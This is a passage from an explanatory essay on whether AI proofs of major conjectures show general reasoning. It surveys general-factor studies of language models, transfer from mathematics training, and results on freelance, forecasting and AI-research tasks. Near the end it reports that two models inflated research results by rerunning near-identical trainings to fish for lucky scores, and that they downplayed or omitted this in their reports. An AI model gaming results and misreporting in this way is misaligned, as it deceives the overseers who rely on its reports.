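These discoveries are in some ways better evidence of breadth than another theorem. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that the public can use, and developers are less likely to have prepared it for Napoleonic letters than for mathematics. But a deciphered letter is also easy to check, because a wrong key would not turn a long message into readable sentences with plausible names and dates. The ciphers therefore extend the evidence to a new subject, but not to problems whose answers are hard to check.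 There is also no count of the ciphers that people failed to solve with AI, although Tomokiyo's list suggests a high success rate.

### Does human guidance count against the model?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AGI has arrived, partly because an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. He thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone.

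Marcus is right that the proof doesn't establish AGI, but the model's need for guidance is a weak reason to think so. A person can have general intelligence and still need help with the hardest problem in a field, as Andrew Wiles did when Richard Taylor helped him repair his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Guidance does make it harder to tell what the model can do by itself, which is a reason to rely more on the October release, where there was little guidance.

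Marcus's second reason is that Claude depended on resources that fields such as medicine and business lack. It used Lean and its library, Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. This is a better argument, but it applies more to the Riemann proof than to the other discoveries. The 2025 Olympiad model used no such tools, and more than half of the October results came without a complete Lean proof. Models can therefore make discoveries without Lean, although training them to do so may have required automatic checking.

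Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he describes as brute force that didn't generalise to much else. Buckmaster had called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in September, but he meant that mathematicians now had to think seriously about their future. Marcus's comparison is a fair warning against inferring too much from one spectacular success, but it is misleading about the machines, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the October model worked on hundreds of different problems at modest cost.

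### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians object more to the idea that solving hard problems is the goal of mathematics than to the claim that AI can solve them. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Axios reports that Tao expects mathematics to leave its "era of proof scarcity". When proofs were scarce, solving a problem was a good proxy because finding a proof usually required a deep understanding of the subject.

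In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. They think a proof is special because a mathematician can in principle check it without trusting anyone else. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted 17 million lines is relying on a kind of testimony, though an extremely reliable one.

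This is a serious argument about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't settle whether Claude reasoned. People can fail to understand a proof that was reached by reasoning, as when a brilliant mathematician with terrible handwriting leaves behind a correct argument that nobody can follow. Bad writing is a problem with AI proofs. In August, Alpöge announced a result about six-dimensional spheres in a nearly 100-page paper he had written using Claude, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written".

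It is also too early to say that the AI proofs lack insight. Within two days of the Riemann announcement, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI tools, though it still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. Alpöge had already drawn on an argument from OpenAI for the Riemann proof, so at least one person had understood an AI's idea well enough to do something new with it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the October results if they come to understand the ideas in them. He adds that people could also leave it to AI to understand and apply those ideas. If models were also good at this, it would be much better evidence of general reasoning than solving more problems.

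Tao also suggested, in a December 2025 post, that AI tools are acquiring a general "cleverness" distinct from intelligence, meaning the ability to solve wide classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc methods, such as brute force or tricks from the training data. Clever methods can count as general reasoning if general reasoning only has to work across domains. Tao's distinction, like Chollet's definition of intelligence, concerns how a system reaches its answers, so the finished proofs can't show whether a system was clever or intelligent in his sense. Claude's chain of √X theta lifts sounds more like the result of a deep analogy than a collection of tricks, but outsiders would need to see the work that led to it to judge. For the October results, OpenAI has published only summaries of the model's attempts on ten problems.

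### The hardest mental work

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. He compares it to Move 37, a 2016 move by AlphaGo that startled expert Go players and turned out to be excellent.

This is now hard to dispute as a claim about finding proofs. The October model failed on about nine problems in ten, but human mathematicians had not solved any of them. A person may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI, but Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Mathematicians also choose questions and invent the concepts for answering them, and these results are much weaker evidence that AI has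 overtaken people at that work.

Yates's claim is about performance, not generality. A system that can do mathematics may still fail at tasks that people find easier, because the tasks that are hardest for people are not necessarily the hardest for machines.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including tasks outside mathematics such as improving AI. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis is the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign. That answers, at least for this problem, the suspicion that AI companies succeed only at famous problems that happen to be easy for machines.

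Yudkowsky's argument is plausible for programming, where software can run and test the code, and the deciphered letters are also consistent with it. But the argument gives no reason to expect the same progress on tasks without a clear test. Williams considers the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. There is no clear test for a wedding plan, and the couple may disagree about what would make it good.

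## Does strength in one domain go with strength in others?

Whether abilities go together is a separate question from whether practice at one improves another. Pupils who do well in geography usually do well in French too, but we wouldn't expect studying geography to improve their French. Researchers compare the scores of many models to see whether those that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at other things. But they have to train a model on mathematics, and test it before and after, to find out whether the training makes it better at other things.

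### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that later researchers found the same pattern across many populations and kinds of test. They measure it with *correlations*, which are 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if one set gives no indication of the other. The values below are invented but typical.

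| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Rotating shapes in the mind | Remembering digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic | 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rotating shapes in the mind | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Remembering digits | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the real average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50. Every correlation in the table is positive, even the one between defining words and rotating shapes, which seem to have little in common. A single number per person can therefore summarise much of the information in the four scores. Psychologists find such numbers with a method called *factor analysis*, and they call the one that covers all the tests the general factor, or *g*. *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, a measure of how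 much people's scores differ.

These correlations justify guessing one ability from another. Someone two standard deviations above average in vocabulary does better than about 98% of people. If vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.5, people with that vocabulary score are on average one standard deviation above the mean in arithmetic, ahead of about 84% of people, and roughly 88% of them score above the mean in arithmetic. An employer who expects a prize-winning mathematician to write a clear report relies on this kind of regularity. The guess can still be badly wrong for one person, since a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation in arithmetic unexplained.

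The prediction works whatever causes the correlations. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that no such thing was necessary. If people have many small, unrelated abilities and each test uses a different selection of them, the selections will overlap and the scores will correlate. Arithmetic and vocabulary tests, for instance, both require reading instructions and concentrating. Krakauer distinguishes the well-established statistical *g* from the disputed psychological *g*, a single capacity that makes people good at everything.

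A general factor also doesn't imply high ability. It describes how the members of a group differ from each other, so a group of animals that can do very little may still have one. Ilić and Gignac mention studies that found one in dogs, orangutans and deer. Saying that AI models have "a general factor of intelligence" therefore doesn't mean that they are generally intelligent, though a reader could easily take it that way.

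### The general factor in AI models

Factor analysis needs many test-takers. By 2023 there were enough language models to try it, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Describing the scores took three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and skill at predicting text. Together these accounted for 82% of the variance, but the statistical model fitted the data poorly, as expected with so few test-takers.

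Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public website and removed the near-copies, since people often upload slightly altered versions of the same model. That left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They named it "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or learned expertise.

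The three-factor and one-factor results may be compatible, because Burnell's three factors were positively correlated (between 0.22 and 0.51), so a general factor could underlie all three. The *ADELE technical blog* offers another reason for the disagreement. Factor analysis can find only the abilities that the tests measure. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover human intelligence, while AI researchers mostly use whatever benchmarks are available.

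The research group Epoch AI publishes the general factor as a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single scale leaves out. It uses *principal component analysis*, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight.

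Several studies from 2026 found larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one dominant factor among 156 models, and Krakauer found one among 19. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that models that were creative in one domain tended to be creative in the others, even after the researchers controlled for the models' skill at unfamiliar reasoning problems. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed the largest sample, more than 4,000 openly available models, in *AI Cartography* (2026). They preferred a description with one general factor and a smaller separate factor for each benchmark.

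| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors with 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor with 65.6% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component with about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% |
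| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | First component with 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | One factor with 81.5%, or 76.8% after allowing for reasoning |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | A general factor and one more for each benchmark |

The percentages in these studies aren't directly comparable, because the first component tends to account for more of the variance when there are fewer tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, it accounts for 60% of the variance in a set of five tests but only 51% in a set of 50. Krakauer's 90% is so high partly because it comes from only five benchmarks. Even so, language models' scores seem to correlate across tests at least as strongly as people's do. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects as for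 those in the same subject.

### Why do the scores go together?

Newer language models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers enough years. The correlation might reflect the models' release dates, much as children aged five to fifteen with bigger feet read better because they are older. Epoch AI warns about this in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer one higher.

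Krakauer checked this by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date, so a model counts as good at mathematics only if it beats others released around the same time. The average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance instead of 90%. Release dates therefore explain some of the pattern but not most of it, at least among these 19 models.

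Model size is a better candidate explanation. Hardy and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, and that this relationship was very stable across the groups and companies that produced the models. After they accounted for the general factor, size explained almost none of the remaining variation in scores on two difficult reasoning benchmarks. But an explanation based on size is compatible with a general ability. If enlarging a network improves its law, chemistry and arithmetic, the network may well have gained something that all three use. It may instead have stored more facts about each subject, and we can't tell which from correlations.

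A more serious rival explanation is that developers train their models to be good at everything. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and each takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want a model that does everything.

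Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data. Models scored high on this component if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but comparatively weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models had not become exceptional mathematicians as a side effect. However, the second component barely stood out from chance, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so its weakness in mathematics did not last, though Anthropic may have removed it by training Claude on more mathematics.

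Hardy's data also suggest that at least one useful ability has to be trained separately. Skill at following exact instructions, beyond what the general factor predicted, had no significant connection with a model's size and depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned it.

Krakauer goes further and argues that models are becoming more specialised underneath the general factor. He removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is weak evidence of specialisation because the first component weighted all five benchmarks almost equally. Removing it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, and five such remainders must have an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not any model specialises. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, including those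 between contest mathematics and PhD-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53). Krakauer also reports that the general factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, but the first figure is based on eight models and the second on four.

All these studies also leave out purpose-built systems, which can't take the tests. Leaving them out can greatly change the correlation between skills. If four chatbots scored 20, 40, 60 and 80 at predicting proteins, and exactly the same at chess, the correlation between the two skills would be 1. If we added a protein program that scored 100 on proteins and 0 on chess, and a chess program that did the reverse, the correlation would drop to −0.43. The studies found the general factor among language models that companies train in broadly similar ways, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI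 as a whole.

People differ much less than AI models do in how they develop their abilities. A new job applicant has the same kind of brain as the people whose scores went into the human studies, and went to a similar sort of school. Similarly, if a new chatbot was trained in the usual way, its mathematics score is a reasonable guide to its other scores. The score is a less reliable guide if developers trained the model unusually hard on mathematics. Companies don't publish the mix of material they train on, so outsiders can't rule this out for the models behind the recent proofs.

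A general score is also less reliable for choosing among the best models than for separating good models from poor ones. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their models by the general factor, only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular job needs more than one overall score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much there is to get through.

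Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. After comparing a language model's ratings with people's, the researchers used the model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

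Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same four scales. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 below what the question demands. Comparing averages would lead to the opposite prediction, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

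For their actual predictions, they trained a small program for each model. The program used a question's ratings and an estimate of how easy the answer was to guess to calculate the model's chance of answering correctly. One way to test the program is to pair a question the model got right with one it got wrong, and check whether the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Random guessing would pick the right question half the time.

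| Questions | How often the program picked correctly |
|---|---|
| From tasks the program had trained on | 84% |
| From tasks left out of its training | 81% |
| From whole benchmarks left out of its training | 75% |

These figures are averages that give more weight to the more capable models. A language model that Zhou and colleagues trained for the same purpose also reached 84% on familiar tasks, but fell to 79% on new ones. The ratings seem to transfer better to new tasks because they describe what makes a question hard, whereas a language model given the question's text can rely on its wording.

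This is a sounder way to reason about machines than the general factor because it doesn't assume that abilities combine as they do in humans. A model's profile also depends only on its own answers, so adding a chess program to the sample wouldn't change the other models' profiles. On new benchmarks, however, the predictions got worse mainly for models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Good predictions are most needed for these models, since all the leading ones now work this way. Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of questions hard enough to make those models fail.

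The profiles also give weak evidence that training in reasoning has wide effects. Models that reasoned at length were better at mathematics and logic, as expected, but also at understanding what people know and believe. Only about 300 questions tested this understanding, and the models also differed in other ways.

Rating an AI discovery on these scales would show which other tasks it is evidence about. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would score extremely high on quantitative and logical reasoning and on mathematical knowledge, and at or near zero on understanding minds. It is therefore a good reason to expect Claude to do well at, say, proving that a piece of software can't crash, but a poor reason to expect it to do well at mediating a dispute between neighbours.

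### Does training in mathematics improve other abilities?

All the evidence so far comes from comparing models that differ in hundreds of ways. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, held everything fixed except the training. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics, using the same problems but different training methods.

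One copy learned by imitating a larger model. The larger model wrote worked answers, the researchers kept those with the right result, and the copy learned to reproduce them word for word. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and received a reward whenever the final result was right. Huan and colleagues then tested the copies on mathematics, on other kinds of reasoning (science questions, programming, planning and medical questions), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. Each score is an average over four tests.

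| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks with little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of worked answers | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The two copies of the model ended up almost equally good at math. But the copy that learned by imitation lost more than half its score on the everyday tasks, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning improved. On the instruction-following test, imitation reduced the score from 69.2 to 42.3, while the score after reinforcement learning was 70.0. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast, regardless of model size, in more than 20 reasoning models that other groups had released.

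In the column for other reasoning, Huan and colleagues print an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning, but the four scores in their table average 51.0. Most of the gain comes from a single planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both trained copies scored above 65. A jump that large from either kind of training may mean that the original model could plan but did not give its answers in the expected form. Without that test, reinforcement learning raised the average across science, programming and medicine by 9.5 points, and imitation raised it by 0.9. The 9.5-point gain is a real benefit from practising mathematics, but it is much smaller than the 26-point gain in mathematics itself.

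The training method may matter so much because a model that learns by imitation has to adopt another model's phrasing, including habits unrelated to getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses among answers it could already have written, so it has less to change. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning altered the model's choice of words much less than imitation did. It mostly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also shifted many words that were irrelevant to the problem.

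The experiment included no copy of the model trained by reinforcement learning on something other than mathematics. If training on crossword puzzles had produced the same 9.5-point gain, the benefit would come from practising careful answers in general rather than from mathematics in particular. Studies of chess lessons in schools had a similar weakness, because the comparison pupils rarely got a different new activity. The experiment also tested only one fairly small model from 2025. Companies now train much larger models by reinforcement learning on many subjects at once, which makes it harder to tell what any one subject contributed.

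Hardy's 2026 data suggest that some kinds of training involve a trade-off. Models tuned to follow instructions did so much better than their general ability predicted, but tended to be worse at "soft" reasoning, such as working out who committed the murder in a detective story. On a scale where 1 means perfectly stable, the first association scored 0.99 and the second 0.47. Nobody assigned the models to their training at random, so the tuning may not have caused either association.

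On the best experimental evidence here, far transfer in AI is therefore possible but modest, and it depends on how the model is trained. Developers don't necessarily need it because, as Epoch AI points out, a company with enough money and data can keep adding subjects to the training and improve the model in each one directly. Customers would get a model with a very wide range, but its success in a new subject would depend on whether somebody had thought to train it on that subject, which general reasoning is supposed to make unnecessary.

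### How today's models do outside mathematics

By late 2026, AI had proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Its results in other fields during the same months ranged from excellent to poor.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

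AI models have done less well at AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a better way to train language models. The test compared their methods with one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The AI agents had never seen the published method and could not use the internet, but each had 3,000 hours on powerful chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved only 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

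Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its repeats out of its report entirely.

Other agents did better at carrying out research than at having ideas. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes giving agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged that the agents made little progress on the questions.

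AI systems now do well at forecasting. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting real events that is open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a gap of 20 points in spring 2025.

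These figures come from at least five models and an unspecified set of forecasting systems, so they can't be combined into a profile of one system. They also measure different things, so 41.3% of projects can't be compared with 15% of a gain. GPT-6 Astra has results from enough different tests for a rough profile.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| Easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* | 96.8% right on a single try |
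| Napoleonic cipher | Solved in six hours, with an engineer |
| Epoch AI's own office work, such as graphics and short articles | 65% on average |
| Freelance projects | About 21% up to professional standard |
| Inventing a training method | The best score of any model, but below the human method, which it already knew |

The office-work figure comes from *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models by the standards they apply to their colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as joint leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October. The two models also tied on freelance projects, as a general factor would predict, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

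GPT-6 Astra is clearly not a narrow system, because it does useful work in every row, whereas AlphaFold could not attempt any of these tasks. A person's results might not be any more even. Most historians who can read a Napoleonic letter could not design a website, and hardly anyone outside AI research could invent a training method. Some of the differences between rows reflect how hard the tasks are.

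Difficulty doesn't explain everything, however. Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, yet the same model's training method brought no improvement. The human inventors of that method needed great skill, but their problem had not been open for 87 years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Fable 5 had an expert's help with the conjecture and none with the training method. Still, if its ability in mathematics were a good guide to its ability in AI research, it would probably have found at least some improvement.

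The training method doesn't fit easily with the popular explanation that AI does well wherever a program can check the answer, because every attempt received a numerical score. However, testing a training method takes hours of computing and the score varies by chance, whereas anyone can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in minutes and be certain of the result. Forecasting doesn't fit easily either, since the answer may take months to arrive, but developers can test a system on many past questions, provided it doesn't already know what happened.

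The freelance results differ most from what one would expect of a person who can prove great theorems. Ordinary professionals complete these jobs every week, yet the best model still falls short on more than half of them. The freelance scores have also changed fastest, rising from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. General improvements in reasoning may have spread to paid work, or developers may have trained their models on many similar projects. The scores would look the same either way, so only a company that trained one model with such projects and another without them could tell which explanation is right.
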